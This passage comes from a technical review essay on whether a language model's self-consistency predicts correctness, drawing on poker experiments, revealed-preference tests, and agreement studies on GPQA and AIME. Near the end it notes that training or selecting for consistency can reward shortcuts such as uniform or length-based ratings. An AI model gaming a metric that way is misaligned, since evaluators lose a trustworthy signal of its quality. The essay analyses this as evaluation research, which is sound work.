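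Kingston and colleagues computed a near-exact equilibrium for each game. At every decision, they asked the model for a move. They then asked what it believed the opponent was hiding, in a separate prompt that didn't show the move. They scored each belief by how much probability would have to move for it to match the equilibrium posterior. A player who gives the king a 50% chance when the equilibrium posterior gives it 75% has an error of 0.25.

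Belief–action consistency measures whether the move is a best response to the belief that the model itself stated. It is a form of self-consistency because it compares two outputs of the same model. A player who gives the king a 50% probability and calls is consistent, although the belief is wrong, but would be inconsistent if it called after giving the king 90%.

### Which players pass a consistency test?

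Kingston and colleagues also ran two more familiar consistency tests. In the first, they renamed the actions but kept them in the same order. No simple player would change its behaviour under this test. A random player would still pick every action equally often, and a player that always takes the first option would still take it. The ideal player, which holds the equilibrium posterior and acts on it, would not change either. All three models changed their play in some games, which is a fault, but consistent play would not have shown that a model was competent.

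The second test reverses the order of the options. A player that always takes the first option changes its move every time, so it fails the test. The random player, the ideal player and a player that always picks the same named action still get perfect scores.

The random player passes the consistency test because Kingston and colleagues compare the probabilities of the actions, and a random player's probabilities are the same in either order. Comparing single moves would catch the random player but also penalise the ideal one, because ideal play sometimes requires randomness. In equilibrium, the second player bluffs with a jack one time in three, so two independent moves in that position match with a probability of only $(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 = 5/9$.

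Two of the models behaved much like the player that always picks the same action. On the reversal test in Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with betting rounds and a public card, Mistral chose the same action in both orders at all 177 decision points compared. But it also made the same choice whenever it had the same set of legal moves, whatever cards it could see. OLMo did the same in Kuhn poker, where it also scored perfectly on the reversal test. In both games, an equilibrium player varies its moves with its cards.

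These habits come partly from the test settings. The models played at temperature 0. When Kingston and colleagues raised it to 0.2, OLMo's moves in Kuhn poker began to vary with the situation throughout. The number of combinations of model, game and opponent in which the model never varied its move fell from 16 to 5.

### Do the models act on their own beliefs?

The next table compares the models with simple players scored in the same positions. For beliefs, one simple player gives every possibility the same probability, and another states the correct belief at its first decision in a hand but never updates it. For moves, the simple player picks legal moves at random. The ideal player has an error of 0 and a consistency of 1.

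| | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief error: model | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Belief error: equal probabilities | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Belief error: never updates | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| Belief–action consistency: model | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| Belief–action consistency: random moves | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |

Qwen's moves close about 24% of the gap between random moves and full consistency, since $(0.528 - 0.376)/(1 - 0.376) \approx 0.24$. Mistral's moves close 9% and OLMo's moves close 5%.

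The random player helps interpret these figures, because some games have many more good moves than others. In Kuhn poker, OLMo's moves matched its beliefs 52% of the time, but random moves would have matched them 50% of the time. In Liar's Dice, a bidding game with up to 12 legal moves, Qwen's moves matched its beliefs 44% of the time, compared with 14% for random moves, so Qwen's result is much better than OLMo's despite the lower figure.

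The result also depends on which simple player is the reference. The models appear modestly skilled relative to equal probabilities, closing 16% to 29% of the gap to the equilibrium posterior, but all three do worse than the player that never updates. That player benefits from the many decisions made before the opponent has acted, when the starting belief is correct. At later decisions, its average error is 0.42 to 0.49, and the models' errors are about 0.42 to 0.43. So after the opponent acts, the models' beliefs are roughly as far from correct as those of a player that ignores the opponent's actions.

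A model's consistency with its own beliefs also didn't show how accurate those beliefs were. In Kuhn poker, Qwen's moves matched its beliefs 32% of the time in the third of positions where the beliefs were most accurate, and 80% of the time where they were least accurate. The pattern reversed in Leduc poker, where its moves matched the most accurate beliefs 91% of the time and the least accurate 48% of the time.

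A player that always makes the same move can still score well if that move happens to be right. For example, in Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces, Qwen got a perfect 1.00 for its use of information because it always played the same suitable move. When the prompt included a record of earlier hands, its moves varied and its score fell to 0.39, close to that of random play.

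Kingston and colleagues therefore apply a check before they accept a belief score. They group a model's decisions by the moves that were legal. If the equilibrium posterior changes within a group but the model gives the same move and the same belief every time, they withhold the score. They also withhold it if the model never faced two different situations, since its response to a change is then unknown. They withheld scores for 19 of 60 combinations of model, game and opponent. The model failed the check in five of these, and the games didn't vary enough to test it in the other 14.

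The rule is lenient, because a model that always makes the same move can pass as long as its stated beliefs change. Mistral's scores in Leduc poker passed this way, although a fixed move can match a changing belief only by coincidence. Kingston and colleagues also counted only the combinations in which the model's moves responded to the situation at more than half of its decisions. On those, Qwen scored 0.19 above random moves, Mistral 0.17 above and OLMo 0.04 below. Qwen's figure covers 12 combinations, but the other two cover only four each.

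These results don't show that the models ignore their beliefs. The prompt about beliefs described an opponent who can't be exploited, but the prompt about moves didn't describe the opponent, so a model might have assumed a different opponent each time and answered both prompts sensibly.

The ideal player also depends on an assumption about the opponent. One of the four opponents in the study bets on every hand, so its bets carry no information about its card, and a player with a queen should still assign a 50% chance that the opponent has the king. That correct belief has an error of 0.25 when measured against the equilibrium posterior. Departing from equilibrium also often lowers the payoff only slightly. At 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc poker, the models' moves were within 0.01 payoff units of the best available move, assuming equilibrium play afterward.

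### Shoppers who choose at random

Economists usually judge whether a shopper chooses well by checking whether the shopper's choices contradict each other. They have no equilibrium to compute, because a preference for tea over coffee is neither right nor wrong. Suppose a shopper has £12 to spend on coffee and tea each week. In the first week, a coffee costs £1 and a tea £2, and the shopper buys two coffees and five teas. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys five coffees and two teas.

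Each basket cost the full £12 in the week the shopper bought it but would have cost £9 in the other week. So in the first week, the shopper could have bought the second basket and had £3 left over, but chose the first. The reverse happened in the second week. If the shopper prefers more to less, no fixed set of tastes explains both choices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A shopper who buys basket A when B is affordable reveals a preference for A over B. If the shopper also buys B when C is affordable, then A is revealed preferred to C. GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through such a chain, the shopper never buys B when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains them, meaning that the shopper always bought the affordable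 basket with the highest utility.

To interpret a pass, we need to know how often a shopper choosing at random would pass. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, simulated consumers who spend their whole budget but divide it at random. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, describe his method as the most lasting measure of how demanding such a test is.

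In the coffee and tea example, we can calculate the pass rate without a simulation. The shopper violates GARP only if they buy fewer than four units of the cheaper drink in both weeks. A random shopper is equally likely to buy any amount of the cheaper drink from 0 to 12 units (treating the drinks as divisible), so the probability of buying fewer than four is one in three each week. The probability of a violation is therefore $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$, so a random shopper passes about 89% of the time.

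A pass on this test is therefore very weak evidence. If an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a shopper has stable tastes or chooses at random, a pass raises the probability of stable tastes from 50% to only 53%. A high pass rate for a whole group can be just as misleading. Suppose 93% of a group pass, and a fraction $r$ of the group chooses at random while everyone else always passes. Then

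$$1 - \frac{r}{9} = 0.93, \qquad r = 0.63,$$

so a pass rate of 93% is possible even if nearly two thirds of the group choose at random.

A test is weaker still if incomes rise while relative prices stay the same, because the budget lines never cross and no shopper who spends the whole budget can fail. Adding budgets that do cross makes a test harder, since 25 budgets form 300 pairs and the choices in any pair may contradict each other.

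Andreoni and colleagues applied Bronars's method to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner, and 9% of them violated GARP. In the other, they traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and 44% did. The second test was also harder, so the difference in violation rates alone doesn't show that people are less rational about risk. Random choosers would have failed the first test 75% of the time and the second 91%, so passing the second is better evidence of stable tastes.

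These figures depend on what "random" means. Bronars also tried consumers whose random choices centre on what real people chose on average. Of these consumers, 44% failed in the sharing experiment, down from 75%, and 86% failed in the risk experiment. Andreoni and colleagues also build artificial people by taking each choice from a randomly selected participant. If these artificial people often violate GARP and the real participants don't, each real person's choices must fit together in a way that chance doesn't explain.

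Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, treat random behaviour as the default hypothesis. They accept that a consumer is approximately rational only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis.

### A consistent mistake

Comparing people with random consumers shows whether a test is hard to pass by luck. But people can satisfy GARP by consistently following a bad rule, so the comparison can't show whether passing the test is what the evaluator cares about.

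*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which such a rule is easy to recognise. 1,182 Dutch adults each divided points between two accounts 25 times, with a different budget line each time. A computer then selected one round and one of its two accounts, with equal probability, and paid out the points in that account.

Someone who always puts everything in the first account satisfies GARP perfectly, because these choices maximise the number of points in that account. But on some budget lines the first account can hold at most 50 points and the second 100. Putting everything in the first then gives an even chance of 50 points or nothing, when the same chance of 100 points was available from the second. Economists say that the second gamble stochastically dominates the first. It offers the same chance of winning and a larger prize, so anyone who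 prefers more money to less should choose it, however cautious they are.

Choi and colleagues measured violations of GARP with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), the largest fraction of the original budgets at which all contradictions disappear. The coffee and tea shopper has a CCEI of 0.75, because each rejected basket cost £9 of the £12 budget. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881.

To detect dominated choices, Choi and colleagues added an imaginary mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped. The accounts are equally likely to pay out, so the swap shouldn't create a contradiction. For the person who put 50 points in the first account, the mirror image is a choice of 50 points in the second account when the first could have held 100. Each allocation would have used only half the budget from which the other was chosen, so the person's CCEI falls from 1 to at most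 0.5. The participants' average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

The mirror-image test provides part of the reference that an ideal chooser would. It rules out divisions of the points that no sensible attitude to risk could justify, but it doesn't determine the best division, which depends on the person's own attitude to risk. To design the test, Choi and colleagues had to use a fact about the task, that both accounts were equally likely to pay. A cleverer consistency test on the original 25 choices could not have replaced this fact, because by Afriat's theorem any choices that satisfy GARP are consistent with maximising some utility function. *Ever since Allais* describes a stricter test, which checks whether the choices fit a utility function that respects dominance.

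Among people, the ordinary CCEI still seems to reflect the quality of decisions to some extent. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher lived in households with 15% to 19% more wealth, after adjustments for income, education and other characteristics. Only 29 of the 1,182 put nearly all their points in the same account throughout. The score may be informative partly because this rule is rare. An evaluator can't assume that such rules are equally rare among language models, given how Mistral and OLMo played poker.

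### Language models as shoppers

Economists have given the same kind of test to language models. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews this work, including a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in four settings: risk, time, social preferences and food. The model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in every setting, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. Andrews considers the test powerful enough for that study's purposes but notes that it used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

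The risk task resembles the Dutch one. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates and receives the payoff from one of them at random. A CCEI of 0.997 makes random choice very unlikely if the budgets cross often enough. But a model that put all 100 points in the first account every time would score 1, so the CCEI alone doesn't show that GPT-3.5 based its choices on the exchange rates.

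Andrews makes a similar point about all tests of this kind. If a model passes, no further test of the same choices could show it to be irrational in the relevant sense. But the utility function that explains the choices could still be terrible, so he recommends using such tests alongside other evaluations.

Newer work suggests that a model's choices can also be coherent in one respect and unreliable in another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied six checks from revealed preference theory to several models. It found a clear difference between how coherent the models were about economic content and how well they ignored features with no economic meaning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results in this field depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the setting.

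Evaluators could at least check for dominated choices without collecting new data. In the risk task, the mirror-image test needs only the exchange rates and the model's existing answers.

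## How well consistency predicts correctness where answers are known

On tasks with an answer key, an evaluator can check whether consistent answers tend to be correct. If they do, consistency may also be a useful guide to correctness on similar tasks without a key.

### When agreement equals accuracy

An evaluator could work out a model's accuracy from its agreement alone if any answer the model gives on a fraction $p$ of trials were correct with probability $p$. Answers it gives on 70% of trials would have to be right 70% of the time, and those it gives on 10% of trials would have to be right 10% of the time. This is the same calibration as the weather forecaster's, with answer frequencies in place of forecasts.

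Suppose a model picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$ on questions of a certain kind. Its expected agreement is then $\sum_i p_i^2$, by the same reasoning as for chance agreement. A single trial is correct if the model picks option $i$ and option $i$ is right. For a calibrated model, option $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, so

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_i p_i \times P(i \text{ is right}) = \sum_i p_i \times p_i = \sum_i p_i^2 = \text{expected agreement}.$$

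If the model splits its answers 70%, 20% and 10% between three options, the chance that two trials match and the chance that a single answer is right are both $0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$. The majority answer is right 70% of the time, so an evaluator who uses majority voting should compare accuracy with the majority share instead of with agreement.

Suppose the questions are all likely to elicit the same misconception, such as the belief that heavier objects fall faster in a vacuum. The model picks the option matching the misconception on 90% of trials and the right option on 10%. Its agreement is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, but its accuracy is 0.10. An evaluator who assumed the model was calibrated would overestimate its accuracy by 72 percentage points.

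A random chooser meets the condition on questions with one right option out of six, since its agreement and accuracy are both one in six. The fit-maximising chooser fails it badly on Huynh's conflict items, where its agreement is 1 but, by definition, it never picks the same option as the posterior-maximising chooser.

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image-recognition networks on the same labelled images, changing only the random elements of the training. They then measured how often the two networks disagreed about new, unlabelled images. If each network is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the images, the two could disagree on any fraction from 0 to $2\epsilon$. In practice, the rate was close to $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks with different random starting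 points were wrong on 33.7% of images on average and disagreed on 30.7%.

The networks disagreed more often than they were wrong on many images, and less often on many others. The overall match between disagreement and error therefore can't be explained by every image being either so easy that all networks got it right or so hard that they all guessed. In that case the two rates would match on each image, since with ten classes, two guessing networks would each be wrong 90% of the time and would also disagree 90% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences cancel out if the networks are calibrated as a group. They add that the same is true of two answers drawn at random from a single calibrated network, which is the case that matters for repeated trials of a language model.

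Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof and a serious criticism. They point out that the agreement rate is the accuracy a model would have if its own probabilities were correct. To know that agreement matches accuracy on new data, the evaluator has to know that the model is calibrated on those data. Checking this requires the reference answers, and an evaluator who has those can measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues saw a draft of the criticism and acknowledge this circularity in the final version of their paper.

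An evaluator could instead assume that a model calibrated on one dataset is also calibrated on another. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on a second dataset that had the same classes but included photographs from another source. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, but calibration could not explain why.

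That straight line would be enough for an evaluator who only wants a ranking. But the evaluator might be ranking a model's answers to decide which to trust, ranking several models, or ranking several prompts for one model. Consistency can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for another.

### Ranking one model's answers

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether a model's more consistent answers are more often right. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course put questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times each at temperature 1, collecting 265,000 answers to 394 questions. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and the rest from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

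Each runner compared two models or two styles of prompt. Several runners usually tested the same question, each with their own prompts. For every question and runner, Ding calculated the majority share and checked whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation between majority share and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but only 0.20 to 0.59.

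The table gives some of the GPQA results. The last column can be calculated from the two columns before it and the overall accuracy. Only the rows for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with a direct answer use the same questions.

| Model | Average majority share | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | Cases with a share of at least 80% | Right in those cases | Right in the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
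| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 52% | 35% |

A calibrated model would have the same figure in the first two columns, but GPT-4.1 has 0.89 and 0.48. When at least 80% of its samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%). Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so high consistency on a question should hardly change anyone's confidence in the answer. Low agreement was a more useful signal, but it occurred in fewer than a quarter of the cases.

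Correlations were higher on AIME, at 0.31 to 0.59, than on GPQA, at 0.20 to 0.38. One likely reason is that AIME problems have many more possible answers. A model that can't solve an AIME problem may produce many different wrong numbers, so its majority share will be low. On GPQA, which has four options, even a model that guesses has a majority share of at least a quarter, and a slight preference for one wrong option can raise that share much further.

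On both tests, the correlation was lower for GPT-4.1 than for mini. Ding could not establish exactly which model versions the runners had used, so a smaller repeat on 48 GPQA questions used fixed versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini, and both got 48% right. The correlation was again lower for GPT-4.1, at 0.35 compared with 0.41 for mini, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that GPT-4.1 was more consistent without being more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that its consistency was a worse guide to its errors.

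Many errors also persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every runner's tests, meaning that at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were right. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because on average only two or three runners tested each question with each model, and because a few GPQA questions may, as Ding suspects, be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer.

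### How much of the agreement comes from option order?

Some of the agreement on GPQA reflected the positions of the options. Ding asked GPT-4.1 and mini 48 questions, each 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on 35%. Both models also picked D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was listed there.

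After shuffling, the accuracy of mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, barely above guessing, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. A bias against D can't explain this by itself, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order and a random shuffle should keep them about even. With so few questions, part of the fall may be chance.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

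Ding also ran the GPQA test on three Anthropic models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the most advanced of the three, had an average majority share of 0.94, and its majority answers were right 58% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but right 63% of the time, a difference of only two or three questions. Consistency predicted Sonnet's errors much better, with a rank correlation of 0.74, than those of Opus, at 0.44, or Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.29. Ding couldn't control the temperature in this test, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

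Models from the two companies often gave the same wrong answer. GPT-4.1 and Haiku were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). The expected figure would have been 31% if their errors were unrelated, after accounting for each model's tendency to pick certain letters. Sonnet's errors overlapped with GPT-4.1's to a similar degree. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if their errors were independent.

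None of these models is at the current frontier, and the GPT-4.1 models were not trained to reason at length before answering. Newer models are likely to get more of these questions right, so their consistent answers may be wrong less than 48% of the time. The mechanism could still apply to them on harder questions.

Ding did find a use for agreement that doesn't depend on whether consistent answers are right. In a simulation, stopping once a question's answers had settled cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate. Further samples rarely change a settled majority, whether it is right or wrong. A scheme that passed questions to a more expensive model when a cheap one answered inconsistently was less successful. It got at most 36% of the GPQA questions right, compared with 40% when mini answered all of them.

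### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and general-knowledge questions. They call an error self-consistent if a model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing as that answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the lack of a similar drop in self-consistent errors suggests that these may not disappear as models improve.

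A consistency check can catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors even though that model's consistent answers are more likely to be right. In an invented example, a small model is consistently right on 45% of questions, consistently wrong on 10% and inconsistently wrong on 30%, while for a larger model these figures are 75%, 10% and 10%. Flagging inconsistent answers catches three quarters of the small model's errors but only half of the larger model's. Yet the proportion of consistent answers that are wrong falls from 18% to 12%, because the larger model gives more consistent answers that are right.

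Tan and colleagues also measured how well several methods detect inconsistent and self-consistent errors. Their measure is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. A method based on how much the samples differ in meaning scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores largely follow from the definition of a self-consistent error, since its samples all have the same meaning.

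Methods that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. When the researchers asked a model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", the scores were 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. A small network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activations scored higher on self-consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86. The activations therefore contain information about these errors that the repeated answers don't, but training such a network requires questions with known answers.

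Adding a second model improved detection further, because the two models' errors overlapped little. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. Ding's higher figures for the errors GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models are not directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 gets about half of the GPQA questions wrong, so the ten errors it shared with Haiku are very roughly two fifths of all its errors, which is still much more overlap than Tan and colleagues found. GPQA's four fixed options may account for some of the difference, because two wrong models have only three wrong answers to choose from.

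### Is the more consistent model the better one?

To choose between models by their consistency, an evaluator needs evidence that more consistent models are also more accurate. For both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, answers with high agreement were right more often than answers with low agreement. But GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini and no more accurate, so choosing it for its consistency would not have improved accuracy on these questions.

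Tiwari's two judges differ in a similar way. Nine people scored 300 short responses by GPT-2, a small early language model, from 0 to 100. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average, so the human standard was very stable. LLaMA-3-8B, the more consistent judge, correlated at 0.275 with the human average, compared with 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 95% intervals overlap widely, so it isn't clear that Qwen ranks responses better.

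Qwen's scores were clearly closer to the human ones. They were off by 18.6 points on average, compared with 27.7 for LLaMA's. Most of LLaMA's error came from a bias toward high scores, which were 23 points too high on average. Repeated scoring can't detect this bias. The better judge also varied with the task. For responses to questions about following instructions, LLaMA's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with people's scores, compared with 0.15 for Qwen's.

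Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared ten models using a different kind of self-consistency. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. In one of their twelve tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is right, adds "none of the above" as an option, and then answers the new question. After a correction for chance, the models averaged 0.40 on this test. They averaged 0.89 on a test that asked them to give a valid example of a concept and then confirm that it was valid.

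Mancoridis and Hitzig tested the models on 491 concepts. For medical concepts, they also had a list of mistakes that language models had made and doctors had confirmed, and they measured how often each model repeated them. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions. The estimated coefficient of 1.116 means that a consistency score 0.2 higher corresponded to about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake ($e^{0.2 \times 1.116} \approx 1.25$).

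The pattern appeared only between models. Within one model, consistency about a concept did not predict how often the model repeated mistakes about it (the coefficient fell to 0.15, well within the range of chance). The result between models is also fragile. It is based on ten models ($p = 0.036$), and it weakened considerably when the researchers left out a test in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then evaluates that answer.

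Another explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they are shown. A model that always answers yes would confirm all of its own examples, valid or not, and so look consistent on that test. It might also perform poorly on medical tasks. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept. Their result is therefore a good reason not to select a medical model by this score, but it is weaker evidence that consistency itself makes models worse.

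### Oesterheld's test with reworded critiques

Oesterheld's experiment uses the dataset of philosophical critiques with expert ratings, so it is closer to the tasks where evaluators most need a substitute for reference answers. He used 398 reworded critiques and sampled 20 to 40 ratings of each version from every model, taking more from models whose ratings varied more.

He wanted to measure whether a model gives both versions of a critique the same rating on average. Let $X$ be its rating of one version and $Y$ its rating of the other. The target is $(E[X] - E[Y])^2$, the squared difference between the true averages. The evaluator only has $n$ samples of each, with sample averages $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$. The squared difference between these is too large on average, because random variation separates them even when the true averages are equal:

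$$E\left[(\bar{X} - \bar{Y})^2\right] = (E[X] - E[Y])^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y)}{n}.$$

Suppose both versions have a true average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the evaluator takes 20 samples of each. The true difference is 0, but the simple estimate averages $(0.04 + 0.04)/20 = 0.004$. A noisy model would look inconsistent for this reason alone. Oesterheld therefore estimates the two variances from the samples and uses them to subtract this excess. The result for a single pair can be negative, but it is correct on average. He uses squared differences because he doubts that any estimator of absolute differences would be correct on average.

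A model could still get a good score by giving every critique nearly the same rating. To prevent this, he divides by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole dataset:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{average over pairs of } \left[(\bar{X} - \bar{Y})^2 - \dfrac{s_X^2 + s_Y^2}{n}\right]}{\text{variance of the model's ratings over the dataset}},$$

where $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the sample variances. The score measures how much a model's ratings change with the wording, relative to how much they change from one critique to another.

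As Oesterheld himself points out, a model can lower its inconsistency score under this correction by using extreme ratings, which raise the variance without making it harder to treat two versions alike. If a model spreads its ratings evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is about 0.083, but if it rates half of the critiques 0 and the other half 1, the variance is 0.25. With the same average difference between versions, the second model's score would be a third of the first's.

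He measured competence with a loss based on how often a model ranks two critiques in a different order from the experts. This loss doesn't penalise a model for using a narrow range of ratings. Higher values are worse for both the loss and the inconsistency score, so a positive correlation means better judges tend to be more consistent.

| Comparison | Number compared | Pearson correlation | $p$ | Rank correlation | $p$ |
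|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same prompt | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 | 0.36 | 0.042 |
| The same, with one outlier added | 32 and the outlier | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5 Nano, different prompts and temperatures | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 | 0.28 | 0.0024 |
| Claude Haiku 3, different prompts and temperatures | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The outlier is a version of Qwen3 that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model. Including it halves the ordinary correlation but hardly changes the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. Even without it, the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Oesterheld thinks the relationship can't be very strong, partly because GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Huynh's correlation between excess and distance from the random chooser is also based on too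 few models.

### Capability as a common cause

Even a reliable correlation across models wouldn't show that measuring consistency gives the evaluator any new information. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, general capability could raise both consistency and competence. A more capable model may understand that two wordings mean the same thing, and it may also be better at judging arguments.

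Suppose that general capability correlates at 0.6 with consistency and at 0.6 with skill at rating critiques, and that nothing else links the two. Consistency and skill would then correlate at $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ across models, close to the 0.38 in the table. Among models of equal capability, the correlation would be zero. This is plausible because Oesterheld notes that performance on the critique dataset closely follows general capability.

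In that case, an evaluator who already knew how the models performed on ordinary benchmarks would learn nothing from their consistency, and making a model more consistent would not make it a better judge. To test whether this is so, an evaluator could compare models of similar capability or adjust for benchmark scores, as Mancoridis and Hitzig did with medical exam questions. Their adjustment was probably incomplete, because the models averaged 90% on those questions, which left little room for their scores to differ.

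Oesterheld's experiments comparing prompts on a single model avoid the problem. He assembled the prompts at random from expert-written instructions and expert-selected examples, and drew the temperature at random between 0 and 1. He later regretted varying the temperature, but it had no significant correlation with either score, so it probably doesn't explain the results. He considers this comparison more important than the one between models because a developer can change a prompt, and picking the most consistent prompt is a crude form of training for consistency.

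For GPT-5 Nano, more consistent prompts tended to give better ratings, but the correlation was weak (0.24). If the two scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the more consistent of two random prompts would give better ratings about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The intervals for nearly all the prompts overlapped, so measurement error probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. More samples and critiques might raise the correlation, but Oesterheld leaves open by how much.

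The result for Haiku 3 is less encouraging than the result for GPT-5 Nano but doesn't contradict it. The 95% intervals for the correlation are about −0.17 to 0.22 for Haiku 3 and 0.06 to 0.40 for GPT-5 Nano, so a true correlation of 0.15 is compatible with both. Anthropic retired Haiku 3 before Oesterheld finished collecting data, so he can't narrow the interval for that model.

### From answerable tasks to unanswerable ones

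An evaluator who applies these results to a task without reference answers has to assume that consistency and correctness are related in a similar way there. That relationship varies widely even between tasks with known answers. For GPT-4.1 mini answering directly, the rank correlation was 0.26 to 0.35 on GPQA and 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME. Someone who had only the AIME results would have overestimated how well consistency predicts correctness on GPQA.

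Jiang and colleagues found similar differences when they trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. For networks pretrained on a large collection of other images, disagreement roughly matched the error rate in most cases. The two did not match when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches classified photographs. An evaluator without labels could not have reliably told these cases from the rest.

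Consistency predicts correctness best when a model's right answers agree and its wrong answers differ from one another. This is plausible for competition problems, where a calculation can go wrong in many ways. But when the task is to rate arguments, a model that gives fluent prose high ratings even when the reasoning is poor makes the same error in every sample.

Training may make the difference larger. Developers can use an answer key to find a model's consistent errors and train it to avoid them, but on tasks without a key such errors are harder to notice and may survive. Validating consistency on tasks with a key would then make it look more trustworthy than it is on other tasks. But the bias could also go the other way, because tests such as GPQA use unusually difficult questions, and models may make fewer confident errors on ordinary ones.

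The test on Oesterheld's critiques is the closest of these to a task without an answer key, but its reference answers are the opinions of six raters. A strong correlation would show that consistent models tend to agree with those raters. If the raters shared a mistaken view of what makes an argument good, a model that always applied that view would appear both consistent and competent.

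## What happens when models are trained or selected for consistency

Oesterheld found weak correlations between consistency and good ratings using prompts that he hadn't chosen for their consistency. A developer who trains a model for consistency, or searches thousands of prompts for the most consistent one, favours whatever raises the consistency score most easily. A judge could become more consistent by reasoning better about arguments, but it could do so sooner by giving every critique the same mark or by marking critiques on their length. Training can produce such habits even if they are too rare in existing models to weaken the correlation.

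### A consistency loss that any feature can satisfy

This problem can be stated exactly for contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for answering yes-no questions from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoping to recover knowledge stored in a model even when its output is false. CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a probe, a simple function that turns activations into a probability.

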